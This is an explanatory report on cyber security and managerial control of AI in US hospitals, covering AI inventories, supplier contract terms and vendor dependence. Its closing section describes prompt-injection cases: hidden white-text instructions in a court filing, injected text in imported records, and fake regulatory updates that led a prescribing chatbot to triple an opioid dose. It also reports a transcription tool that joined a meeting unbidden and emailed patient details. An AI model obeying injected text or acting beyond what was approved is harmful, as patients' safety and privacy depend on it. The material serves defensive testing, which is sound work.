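# Cyber security and loss of managerial control in AI-driven hospital systems

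## What hospital AI does and what losing control of it means

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate, write clinical notes, answer patients' messages and plan beds and staff. Increasingly, they also use AI agents, which plan a series of steps and operate other software to carry them out, for example to book a visit or prepare an order. The managers who answer for these systems have to maintain both cyber security and managerial control. Cyber security means stopping people from reading, changing or disabling hospital systems without permission. Managerial control means that those answerable for a hospital service can know what an AI system does, limit it, correct it, stop it and account for it. Now that AI can act through other software, a security failure can easily lead to a loss of managerial control, and vice versa, although early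 writing on hospital AI treated the two as largely separate.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 81% of US hospitals used AI of some kind, based on 2,203 acute care hospitals' answers to a national survey in 2025. Generative AI, which produces new text, was in use at 77% of hospitals, more than double the share of the year before. Hospitals with any AI used it for an average of about nine of the sixteen purposes listed in the survey. One knowledgeable person answered for each hospital, so the figures probably miss tools that staff use without telling anyone.

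### The kinds of system in use

About 55% of US hospitals use AI to help interpret medical images. Usually the software marks a suspicious area and a radiologist decides what it is, but AI can also interpret the image on its own. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* examines the risks of having a standalone AI replace a physician in reading screening mammograms. It lists 23 risks, 21 of which also affect other areas of the hospital's business.

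Risk prediction is even more common, with 70% of hospitals using it for inpatients. The Epic Sepsis Model, for instance, raises an alert when a patient's data suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, sells electronic health record systems, which hold a hospital's notes, results, orders and medication lists. More than 3,700 hospitals have Epic's software, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

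Note writing is the most common use, at 73%. Epic's Chart with Art listens to the conversation between clinician and patient, then drafts a note for the clinician to check. Such tools rely on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and can read and write language. Hospitals also use this technology to communicate with patients. About 42% use AI to write messages for the patient portal, and 32% have a chatbot that patients can use directly. In March 2026, Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, became the first to switch on Epic's Ask Emmie, which answers health questions using the patient's own record.

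Planning beds and staff is an older use. *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies in the Healthcare Industry* (Lee and Yoon, 2021) describes the command centre at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which combines data from 14 IT systems and receives 500 messages a minute. A hospital administrator credited it with assigning emergency patients a bed 30% faster.

AI agents are the newest kind of hospital AI. In February, Oracle (2026), another supplier of health records, announced that its Clinical AI Agent could listen to an appointment and draft orders for laboratory tests, scans and prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, it also drafts referrals and follow-up appointments, and a physician reviews and approves the drafts. There is little evidence that agents help patients. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents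 in clinical practice*, graded 29 agents for clinical, administrative and research work. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and none had been tested in a prospective study of its effect on care.

### How data reach a model and come back as care

In a hypothetical example, a hospital discharges 300 patients a week and uses an AI discharge assistant. The assistant reads the patient's record, drafts the instructions the patient takes home, prepares changes to the medication list and books follow-up appointments. The example is realistic. Richwine and colleagues found that 34% of US hospitals already generate discharge summaries with AI, and Oracle's agent drafts prescriptions.

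Suppose a woman with heart failure is about to go home from hospital. Her monitor and the laboratory's analysers have sent days of readings to her electronic health record, which also holds notes from nurses and doctors and a scanned letter from her family doctor. When the ward doctor marks her as ready to leave, the record system sends this material to the model through an application programming interface, a set of rules by which one program requests data or actions from another. The model may well run on the supplier's computers, outside the hospital. It returns draft instructions, two proposed changes to her tablets and an appointment. The doctor has to sign the instructions and the tablet changes, but the appointment goes straight into the clinic's calendar. Whatever the doctor signs becomes part of the record, and the next program or person to read it will treat it as fact.

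Several parties answer for parts of this route. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* places clinical accountability on the licensed professional who approves a decision, responsibility for a document on whoever signs it, and oversight of the system's configuration on a named owner such as a clinical lead. A fuller list for the invented hospital also has the board, the IT security staff and the supplier:

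| Who | Part of the route | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The decision to use the assistant at all | Accepting the risk and paying for the checks |
| Clinical manager | The assistant's tasks and settings | Deciding what it may do and following its results |
| IT security | Devices, record system, connections and logins | Keeping intruders out, and finding those who get in |
| Clinician | The drafts on the screen | Checking instructions and medication changes before signing |
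| Supplier | The model and its updates | Making it work as described, and reporting faults and changes |

The boundary between hospital and supplier is the hardest to keep clear. At a conference in November 2026, an executive at the record supplier Epic said that hospitals and their patients choose which applications to connect, and that Epic could not act as gatekeeper for all of them (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). A manager who assumes that Epic has vetted every connected tool is therefore wrong by Epic's own account. Yet the supplier often knows far more than the hospital about how a tool works. Among hospitals that generate discharge summaries with AI, 67% get the tool solely from their record supplier.

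### What an intruder can damage

Security specialists sort the harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the data. The US health department defines a data breach as the impermissible use or disclosure of protected health information (cited in Lee and Choi, 2021). AI tools create new ways for a breach to happen. For example, a single undetected flaw in the code of a triage tool connected to the health record could silently expose patient data (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026).

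Integrity means that data and software change only as the people responsible for them intend. AI adds a weakness because a change too slight for a person to notice can alter a model's answer. *Real-world application, challenges and implication of artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites a study in which adding noise to images of harmless moles, or just rotating the images, caused a model to classify the moles as malignant. In a hospital skin clinic, that error could lead to needless surgery.

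Availability means that systems work when staff need them. In September 2020 hackers disabled the computers of a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman in critical condition had to go to another hospital, where she died. Kiener (2020) described her death as the first reported after a cyber-attack, but the sequence alone does not establish that the attack caused it.

Integrity is the main security concern for the discharge assistant, because a wrong dose of a blood thinner looks like any other dose and staff may miss it. An outage is less worrying because staff on the ward notice within minutes and write the instructions by hand.

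### Where "loss of managerial control" comes from

The phrase "loss of managerial control" appears in Lee and Yoon's 2021 article, a review of literature and published cases by two business-school researchers. The article lists five challenges for AI in health care, of which cyber security is the third and loss of managerial control the fourth, but it does not connect the two. The passage on cyber security deals mostly with privacy and the sharing of patient data, and does not discuss intruders who change what a system does. The passage on control does not discuss software that does not work as intended.

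Lee and Yoon argued that health care has spread beyond the hospital into phone apps and home monitoring. Running it takes consultants and specialists in information technology and other fields, so care becomes "a team sport" of internal and external experts. In their view, the traditional bureaucratic hierarchy no longer fits, and administrators "may sense the loss of managerial control". They saw this as "a new form of governance" rather than a disaster, with a living system connecting every device and person around the patient.

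This is weak evidence. Lee and Yoon offered no data on what administrators could or could not do, and a manager's sense of control may not match the control they actually have. Lee and Yoon were right about the dependence, though. Of the US hospitals that now use generative AI, 85% use tools from third-party developers. The optimistic half of the argument is weaker, because a network of experts can govern a service only if somebody in it can make decisions and answer for them. A few pages earlier, Lee and Yoon had left open whether the design firm, the hospital or the medical staff should take responsibility when AI-assisted treatment goes wrong.

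Other papers also treat cyber security and control separately. *Artificial intelligence in hospitals* (Mirbabaie, Hofeditz and colleagues, 2021) drew 18 ethical principles from 15 core papers. One principle was robustness against cyber-attack and another was control by trained physicians, each based on a single paper. *Transformative promise and implementation challenges* brings together more recent studies of managers, which list worries about data security and about how the algorithms work as separate items.

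### Control of software that acts

Most of the systems Lee and Yoon described gave advice or information, and a doctor who distrusted the advice could ignore it. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* describes a change from static predictive models, which deliver one output for a person to review, to agents. An agent starts a sequence of actions that can take hours or days, draws on several sources of data and changes its behaviour in response to intermediate results. Once an agent has acted, for example by booking an appointment, being able to ignore its advice gives a doctor little control.

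In March 2026 Epic presented Agent Factory, a drag-and-drop platform on which hospitals build their own agents, which can span scheduling, referrals and the patient portal. In MedCity News' *Epic Is Letting Health Systems Build Their Own Agents*, Adam Farren, the head of a rival health-records company, praised the approach but doubted that hospitals were ready for it. He advised them to begin with narrow agents, because broad workflows leave more room for error. Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that by October Epic's agents could fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its own software in 2027. Rules have lagged behind. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should grow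 as a system's autonomy grows, or who is accountable when its actions contribute to harm.

Control in this wider sense comes down to five abilities. For the discharge assistant they look like this:

- Know: the manager can find out what the assistant reads, which version of the model is running and what it did yesterday.
- Limit: the manager can let it book clinic visits and bar it from, say, insulin doses.
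- Correct: staff can put right a wrong dose or appointment, and can get the supplier to mend the fault behind it.
- Stop: whoever is on duty at three in the morning can switch it off, and patients still get home safely.
- Account: the hospital can later show a patient, a regulator or a court what happened and who decided it.

The list resembles what staff ask for. Participants in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, stressed traceability, human intervention, organisational responsibility and clear boundaries on autonomy. Many hospitals would struggle to provide these. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a 2025 market-research survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident of producing a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. The survey measured confidence and came from a commercial pollster, so it gives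 only a rough idea of what hospitals can do.

None of the five abilities requires a person to approve every action, and medicine has used devices that act without such approval for years. Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, gives the example of the implantable defibrillator, which monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers treatment automatically when the rhythm meets programmed criteria. A cardiologist sets the criteria, can read out what the device did, and can reprogram it or turn it off, so it is under control by the five-part definition. The comparison is limited because a defibrillator responds to heart rhythm with a small set of treatments, whereas the discharge assistant takes in free text from anyone whose words end up in the record. A defibrillator also has its limits built in. Ardic (2026) notes that human oversight of clinical agents is a deployment safeguard rather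 than one of the agent's own capabilities, so the hospital and its supplier have to add it.

### How attack, malfunction and dependence take control away

An agent works under permissions that the hospital gave it, so an attacker who can change what the agent reads may be able to use those permissions without stealing a password. One method is prompt injection, which means placing text in a language model's input to change the model's output or actions. If the scanned letter in the heart patient's record contained such text, the assistant might prepare a harmful medication change, and the log would record an authorised system performing an authorised kind of task.

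Weak control then helps the attacker again. If nobody at the hospital knows how many medication changes the assistant prepares in a normal week, nobody will notice an abnormal one. Noticing also does little good if nobody can stop the assistant. Every new connection to an outside application gives staff more to monitor, and attackers have AI too. In MedCity News' *The Same AI That Helps Patients Is Being Used to Attack Them* (2026), Karen Habercoss, who heads information security and privacy at the University of Chicago Medicine, says her health system is building a governance structure to manage the risk of faster and more sophisticated attacks.

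Control can also fail without an attacker. Within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose by 43% across 24 hospitals. Xu and colleagues give this as an example of drift, the change in a model's performance when patients, practice, data or the model itself changes. Agents make malfunctions harder to contain, because one mistake can affect a chain of later actions before a person steps in. *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare* makes a similar point about separate AI systems. Risks stay contained while each system works alone on a simple task, but errors can spread once the systems exchange data. The discharge assistant might misread a dose, repeat the error in the patient's instructions and book her blood test to suit it. A doctor who compared the dose, the instructions and the booking might then miss the error,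 because all three would agree.

Gradual dependence is the cause closest to what Lee and Yoon had in mind, and its start is the hardest to date because no failure marks it. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi describe an extreme form among clinicians who build software by describing it to a language model and never read the code. They call the result "comprehension abdication", in which the clinician cannot explain the tool, foresee how it will fail or reliably change it. They found no published health care incident traced to such a tool, and they suspect that the practice is too new. They also argue that ready-made agent platforms move the same loss of understanding from the individual clinician to the hospital's purchasing.

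The three causes need different responses. An attack requires isolating the system and preserving evidence, a malfunction requires a repair, and dependence requires staff, skills and contract terms that the hospital should have secured long before. The causes also compound each other, because a hospital that no longer understands its software will struggle to recognise a fault or an intruder. Suppose that after two years, the nurses who used to write the invented hospital's discharge instructions have moved to other work, and only the supplier can explain how the assistant chooses a follow-up date. The assistant has not been attacked, its instructions are good and its off switch still works, but no manager would dare to turn it off with 300 patients a week waiting to go home.

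## Listing every AI system and setting terms with suppliers

A hospital can only control the AI that its managers know about, so it first needs an AI inventory, which lists every AI system in the hospital and the facts a manager needs about each. Much of the practical advice on making one comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The Council advises the US government on threats to health care, and its cyber security group has more than 480 member organisations, including hospitals, insurers and suppliers. In the foreword, the guide's co-leads warn that many health organisations have incomplete or outdated lists of their suppliers, let alone of the AI inside those suppliers' products.

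### Finding the AI

A hospital can start its list of AI systems from its purchase records. Under the guide's sample policy, anyone who wants to buy a product must state whether it contains AI, and information security, IT and compliance must all approve the purchase before it goes ahead. This covers new purchases but misses free tools and products that gained AI after the hospital bought them.

Products can gain AI features after a hospital buys them. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council, many organisations that take stock discover medical devices that gained AI through an update, record systems in which AI decision support had been switched on, and office software in which AI features had been switched on. None of these changes had triggered a risk assessment. The hospital therefore has to question its existing suppliers as well as new ones. It can ask each for an AI bill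 of materials, which lists the AI features in a product, whether they are turned on, and which models and outside services they depend on. The list should include features that are turned off, because a later update may turn them on.

A hospital can identify medical devices that contain AI more quickly by comparing its equipment list with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of authorised AI devices. But the FDA does not regulate the tools that listen to appointments and draft notes, so this method misses the most common use of AI in US hospitals.

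IT staff can also search the network for traffic to known AI services, lookups of those services' internet addresses, downloads large enough to be a model, and computers under unusually heavy load. These searches miss a nurse who uses a chatbot on her own phone over a mobile connection, because that traffic never crosses the hospital's network. A model that the record supplier runs on its own computers is also hard to spot, because the hospital sees only its normal traffic with that supplier. The guide adds that such monitoring must respect privacy law, since it also reveals what employees do all day.

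Login logs can help find some of the AI systems missing from the list. They show which programs have their own accounts and which outside applications staff have allowed to access their accounts. An account that opens hundreds of records in a few minutes is probably used by a program, even if it is in a person's name.

The remaining method is to ask departments. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical information and software, reported the views of a panel of health organisations on AI tools that staff use without formal approval. The panel generally agreed that staff turn to these tools when the hospital has not provided one that meets their needs, and that managers should treat the discovery as feedback rather than misconduct. This is sensible because a ward clerk who expects a disciplinary hearing will not mention the tool. It also helps to ask staff what software they use for letters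 and rotas, because many will not know that a product contains AI.

Staff now build their own AI tools as well as using existing ones. The email security company Paubox surveyed 151 health care leaders, and 70% had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security. Nearly nine in ten also said that their security or compliance teams check AI-written code for patient data before launch, at least in most cases. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* that both answers can be true because a review covers only the code that someone submits. The Council's guide leaves home-made tools to a separate framework, so a hospital that follows the guide fully could still miss them.

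### What an entry records

An entry has to tell a manager who has never seen the system what it does and whom to call. Imprivata (2026), a company that sells hospitals software for managing logins and access, suggests asking of each AI agent who owns it, which sensitive systems it can reach, whether it can take action, and what happens when it behaves unexpectedly. For the discharge assistant in the invented hospital, a full entry might look like this:

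| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Clinical manager for discharge, with a named deputy for nights and weekends |
| Purpose | Preparing adult inpatients' discharge papers and follow-up |
| Data read | Notes, test results, monitor readings, medication list, scanned letters from outside the hospital |
| Actions allowed | Drafts instructions and medication changes for a doctor to sign; books clinic visits without a signature |
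| Login | Its own account, separate from any doctor's |
| Supplier | The record supplier, which rents the language model from a second company |
| Version | Assistant release 4.2, installed 14 September 2026; underlying model last changed 9 November 2026 |
| Fallback | Nurses write instructions on a paper template, a pharmacist checks the medication list, clerks book visits by phone |
| Impact level | High |
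| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the model or the task changes |

The version field has two dates because the model's developer can change the model without the record supplier issuing a new release of the assistant. A hospital that recorded only "release 4.2" would think the assistant hadn't changed since September.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council sorts AI into low, medium, high and critical impact. Medium means that people keep full control and review every output. The assistant doesn't meet that definition because nobody signs the appointments, though a manager might assume that a doctor signs everything. The assistant also proposes medication changes, and the council's guide gives automated dosing recommendations as an example of high impact.

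The review date guards against permissions that remain after they are no longer needed. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) describes "agent sprawl", in which departments and suppliers each add agents until a health system has duplicate agents, unclear accountability, and access rights left over from finished projects. The paper proposes a registry that gives every agent an identity. Its blueprint is based on standards and earlier literature and has not been tested.

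The Council gives the job of keeping the list to the IT staff who track equipment and makes the chief information officer answerable for it. Clinical managers will have to report changes in how systems are used, because an IT department cannot see that a ward has started using the assistant for children.

### How much AI escapes approval

Imprivata commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy, and published the results in September 2026. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) states that 72% of respondents reported that "AI tools or agents are deployed without formal IT approval at least occasionally". *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) gives the frequency as "at least sometimes".

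Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, left out those qualifiers, and the opening of TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) applied the figure to AI agents alone. With the qualifiers included, a hospital that found one unapproved note-taking tool last spring counts the same as a hospital with fifty unapproved agents, so the figure cannot show what share of hospital AI is unapproved. The exact question is also unavailable. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, notes that the survey's methodology page omits the questionnaire, the response rate, and how and when Vanson Bourne recruited people.

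The same survey found that 28% of organisations had AI agents in production, 44% were piloting or testing them, and another 21% planned to deploy them within a year. Imprivata sells a remedy for the problem the survey covers, and its report ends with a product pitch.

Independent data provide only a partial check on the 72% figure. Richwine and colleagues analysed a national survey that was not promoting a product, but they estimated how many hospitals use AI and for what, so their results cannot confirm the figure. They did find that generative AI spread rapidly, which makes the figure believable because approval committees rarely speed up that much. Evidence from staff also supports it. Wolters Kluwer surveyed 518 health care providers and administrators in December 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*. Wolters Kluwer (2026)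 found that providers used unapproved tools however long they had practised, largely to work faster. But Wolters Kluwer, like Imprivata and Paubox, sells to hospitals. Together, the surveys are good evidence that unapproved AI is common, but they do not reliably measure how much there is.

One breakdown in the Imprivata survey suggests that the 72% partly depends on how hard people have looked, since a hospital where nobody has searched can honestly answer "never". Where a chief AI officer oversees AI strategy, 73% of leaders reported unapproved deployment, compared with 54% under a chief information officer and 44% under a chief information security officer. Appointing a chief AI officer is unlikely to make staff break the rules. More likely, these officers find more unapproved deployment, or hospitals with a lot of AI are the ones that appoint them.

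The survey also shows why a search of login logs can miss AI agents. Brinsa reports that 35% of the organisations run clinical agents under identities delegated by clinicians, and another 46% use both delegated identities and separate software accounts. Only 16% use separate accounts alone. An agent working under a doctor's login may appear in the log under the doctor's name, so the IT department may never learn that the agent exists. Even so, 86% of the leaders were fairly confident that they could fully control what their agents do.

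### The note-taker that joined hospital rounds

A case from Ontario, Canada, shows how an unapproved tool can reach patients' details without anyone at the hospital choosing to use it. The fullest account is a letter to the unnamed hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). Most of the facts in the letter come from the hospital's own report.

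Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes a physician who left a hospital in June 2023. He had been receiving invitations to its online hepatology rounds, a recurring meeting about patients with liver disease, at his personal email address, against hospital policy. The organiser did not remove him from the invitation when he left, so the meetings stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings, on his own device, and it had access to that calendar. On 23 September it used the meeting link to join the rounds and recorded them without notice, although the physician had stopped attending.

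The doctors discussed seven patients. After the meeting, Otter automatically emailed a summary, with access to the full transcript, to the 65 people on the invitation. The material included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital learned what had happened from this email.

The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and told all 65 to delete the message. Fifty-three replied that they had deleted it or had never received it, and the other twelve appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond. It reported the breach to the commissioner's office on 17 December, almost three months after the meeting. The same day, it wrote to five of the seven patients, as the other two had died.

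Several ordinary checks would have prevented this. If the hospital had removed the physician from its calendar invitations when he left, fifteen months before the meeting, Otter would have had no link to follow. The commissioner's office recommended auditing the whole leaving process, including calendars. Enforcing the rule on work email addresses would probably have had the same effect, because the invitations would have gone to an account that the hospital could close. An online lobby would have kept the tool waiting until the host let it in, and the office recommended making lobbies compulsory whenever staff discuss patients. A host in a hurry may still admit a familiar name, so the hospital's revised policy also tells staff to read the participant list and remove any unapproved tool before they begin.

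Some of the hospital's other fixes would not have stopped this breach, though they may well prevent a different one. The hospital set its firewall to block Otter and similar tools on the premises, but this tool belonged to a former employee and ran off site. It also added AI to its privacy training, but the physician had last taken that training in 2022. An inventory of the hospital's own AI would have missed Otter too, which is a good reason to also list the places where outside software can get in, such as recurring meetings, shared calendars and mailing lists.

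The commissioner's office also faulted the hospital for relying on the physician when it tried to recover the recording. As custodian of the data, the hospital should have written to Otter directly. The hospital had never approved the tool, so it presumably had no contract with Otter that set out how to get patients' data deleted.

### Terms to agree with suppliers

The hospital can settle such questions in advance with an approved supplier. The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers standard software contracts insufficient for AI because a model can change or become less accurate after the hospital signs. Its guide sets out clauses that practitioners recommend hospitals negotiate, but it gives no data on how often suppliers accept them.

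A hospital may sign with one company and receive services from three or four, so the contract should first identify who does the work. The guide recommends a list of every outside model, AI service and data provider, notice of any changes to it, and a right to reject particular subcontractors. Subcontractors should have the same security and privacy duties as the supplier. For the discharge assistant, the list would name the company whose model reads the heart patient's notes. Without it, the hospital could read about a break-in at that company and not realise that its own patients were affected. Separate technical checks of provenance are still needed because the list relies on the supplier's word.

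Suppliers need to give hospitals notice before changing the model. The guide's example terms are 30 days' notice for routine updates and 72 hours for security patches, with release notes, a test copy, a way to return to the old version, and a right to delay or refuse the change. At 300 discharges a week, an unannounced change that staff noticed after 30 days would have affected nearly 1,300 patients. The right to refuse is the hardest term to obtain in practice, because a supplier that runs one shared model for hundreds of hospitals cannot easily keep an old version running for one of them. Refusing a security patch also leaves the hospital with the vulnerability that the patch would have fixed.

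The hospital can investigate problems for itself only if it has access to the logs. The Council recommends a right to audit the supplier's security and, for high-risk uses, access to the reasons behind a model's decisions. It also lists audit trails, records of staff overriding the AI and users' prompts among the data to recover when a system closes. A hospital would do better to secure access to these records from the first day. The contract for the assistant should require a log of what the model read, which version ran, what it proposed and what the doctor changed, and should let the hospital retrieve this log without the supplier's permission.

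The guide suggests several deadlines for reporting incidents. The contract section allows 24 to 48 hours for security incidents, the section on privacy agreements allows two days for incidents involving AI, and the section on incident response allows two to 24 hours, depending on severity. The discharge assistant handles about 43 patients a day, so with a 48-hour deadline, some 86 people could go home before the hospital hears of a dosing fault. Two hours is the right deadline for that kind of fault. As well as break-ins, the clause should cover degraded performance and odd model behaviour, which the Council wants suppliers to report but a supplier might otherwise treat as an internal matter.

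Patient data can help a supplier improve its model, but under the recommended terms the supplier may not train on them without the hospital's explicit written consent. The contract must also separate training data from the data the tool needs to do its job. Consent is difficult to take back because, once a model has been trained on patient records, traces may remain in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and deleting the original files does not remove them. A hospital may sometimes have reason to consent, since a model that never learns from its patients may serve them less well, and the guide acknowledges the supplier's need to improve its models. But the hospital should decide this deliberately rather than by accepting standard terms.

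Exit terms belong in the first contract, because a hospital has little bargaining power once it is leaving. The Council recommends at least 12 to 18 months' warning before a product ends, return of the data in a usable format within about 30 days of termination, proof that the supplier has destroyed its copies, and help with the move. The guide recognises that many suppliers build on models from companies such as OpenAI, which retire models on their own timetable. A record supplier can promise 18 months' warning and then lose the underlying model in six. The hospital should ask what the supplier will do in that case and who will pay to test the replacement, since a new model may not perform as the old one did.

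### What a small hospital can demand

A large hospital group can negotiate most of these terms, but a rural hospital with forty beds will often just be given a standard contract to sign. The Council's list of market risks includes one-sided terms and suppliers that refuse to sign a hospital's privacy agreement. Bettelheim notes that rural hospitals and clinics may need AI most, because their budgets are tight and their staff are overworked, but could be especially vulnerable.

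A small hospital's best leverage with suppliers is the law. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a contract called a business associate agreement before a supplier handles patient data. According to TechInformed, the US health department counts a software supplier as a business associate when it needs access to protected health information. If a supplier of that kind will not sign, the hospital cannot lawfully give it the data, whatever the hospital's size. The agreement is also a natural place for the ban on training and the deadline for reporting incidents.

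The next best requests take the supplier almost no extra work. A company that has already prepared a list of its models, a security report and release notes for a large customer can send the same files to a small one. The guide has a shorter set of baseline questions for small and rural organisations, and it encourages hospitals to share their strategies. Neighbouring hospitals that use the same record system could also send the supplier one joint list of demands.

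A small hospital probably has nobody to audit a supplier's security, so it loses little by giving up the right to an audit. A veto over subcontractors is also of limited use if the hospital cannot assess them. Notice of model changes and the return of data are worth insisting on, because even a small hospital can act on them. For example, it can check twenty discharge letters by hand after an update.

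A hospital can also decline to buy. In the guide, the hospital writes down the problem and asks whether it needs AI to solve it before any talks with suppliers begin. For a hospital that discharges fifteen patients a week, a good template and a pharmacist's phone number might work as well as an AI assistant.

### Depending on one supplier

Good contract terms protect a hospital less when it cannot leave the supplier. Most US hospitals that generate discharge summaries with AI get the tool only from their record supplier. They have sound reasons to do so, since the tool already works with the record system, there is one contract to manage, and one company is responsible when something breaks. Buying from many suppliers leads to duplicate agents and inconsistent controls.

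A hospital can gradually lose control to a supplier it depends on. Suppose the invented hospital's record supplier announces that the assistant will now also choose which patients get a follow-up call. The contract lets the hospital refuse, but the same company holds the patient records, runs the model, keeps the logs and employs the only people who understand how the parts fit together. If the hospital refuses, it might have to stay on an old version that the supplier no longer wants to support. To leave, it would have to find and test a replacement, retrain ward staff and perhaps replace the record system too. So the clinical manager agrees, and the supplier has in effect decided how the hospital follows up its patients, without any cyber attack or breach of contract.

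Hospitals also depend on suppliers for knowledge about their AI systems. If the supplier reports that the assistant's error rate is 1%, a hospital with no test cases of its own cannot check that figure. The Health Sector Coordinating Council notes that hospitals rely on suppliers even more during AI incidents than during ordinary ones, because models and their training data are so complex. Supplier outages make this dependence obvious, but it also exists when the systems are working normally.

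A second supplier is expensive, and few hospitals will run two discharge assistants side by side. It is cheaper for a hospital to stay ready to switch suppliers. It can store its own copy of the logs, keep a few hundred past discharges with correct answers for testing any assistant, and make sure that some of its staff can still explain how the current one is set up. Once a year it can also ask the supplier for a full export of its data and try to open the files, so that it discovers any long delays or unreadable formats before it needs the data.

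## Testing whether inserted text can change the AI's decisions

A tester can add a false passage to copies of the few hundred past discharge records that a hospital keeps for comparing suppliers, and see whether the assistant's decisions change. This imitates prompt injection, in which an attacker plants such a passage.

### Why a model may follow text it should only read

The discharge assistant's model receives the supplier's standing instructions, the ward doctor's request and the patient's record as one long string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to this design, because nothing inside the model separates instructions from data.

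In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Language models offer no such separation. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give priority to the supplier's instructions, or by putting markers around text from outside. But David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises readers to beware of any product whose maker claims to stop it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

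In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the AI system, for instance as a user of a hospital chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the system reads later, such as a CV with a hidden instruction for the employer's AI to approve the applicant. Outsiders cannot type into the discharge assistant, so indirect injection is its main risk.

Injected text can be a command or a persuasive false claim. A command to abandon the model's task and give a particular answer looks odd in a medical record. Persuasive text might instead cite a guideline that does not exist, or report that a team of specialists agreed on the wrong drug. Clinicians routinely write sentences like these, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions will pass them. An honest mistake in a referral letter can mislead a model in the same way, so a test with persuasive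 text also shows how the assistant handles ordinary errors.

### Where the text can get in

The "data read" field in the AI inventory is the best place to start looking. A hospital assistant may have several entry points:

- **Imported notes and letters.** Another clinic's letter enters the record as a scan or a file. Staff often copy old notes into new ones, so a false passage can outlast the document that brought it in.
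- **Patient messages.** Whatever a patient types into the portal or a questionnaire may become part of what the model reads.
- **Retrieved documents.** Some assistants look up guidelines or research papers before they answer. An attacker who can alter one of those documents can reach every patient whose case calls it up.
- **Images.** A scan can contain writing that is too faint or too small for a radiologist to notice, and many images come from outside the hospital.
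- **Browser add-ons.** A malicious extension can change a clinician's or patient's message after they send it and before the model receives it.

HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) reports that hidden text in imported records could take over an AI note-writing tool that documented more than two million patient visits a week. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, did not name the tool and reported no criminal use of the flaw. Its most useful observation for a hospital is that the supplier held all the usual security and privacy certificates, none of which required a test for prompt injection.

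### Attempts outside the laboratory

SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that a man suing a bariatric clinic group in a US court hid instructions in a filing, in tiny white type, for any AI that processed the document to take his side. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and withdrew his right to file electronically. Someone could hide instructions in a letter to a hospital in the same way, and a doctor reading it on screen would see only blank space where they were.

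The best-known medical case involves Doctronic, a company whose AI renews some prescriptions in a Utah pilot without a doctor's direct approval. In January 2026, the security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot by giving it fake regulatory updates. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot then set its standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, at three times the usual level for most adults.

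Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said that the Utah version can only renew existing prescriptions, from a fixed list of 190 medications that excludes controlled substances. Software outside the language model checks the dose. Mindgard's founder said his firm could not prove or disprove that a different version existed.

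Both sides could be right, because Mindgard showed that the chatbot would write dangerous advice, and Doctronic described limits that would keep such advice from becoming a prescription. But the evidence that those limits hold comes from Doctronic and its partner, the state of Utah. A hospital's own test should therefore record what the assistant does as well as what it writes. A changed dose in a draft is less serious if access limits or a doctor's approval keep it from reaching the patient.

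Confirmed attacks of this kind on working hospitals are hard to find in public reports. *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes a laboratory study from South Korea rather than an attack on a hospital. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because a persuasive false note looks like any other note, and a hospital that does not log what its AI reads would have trouble noticing an attack.

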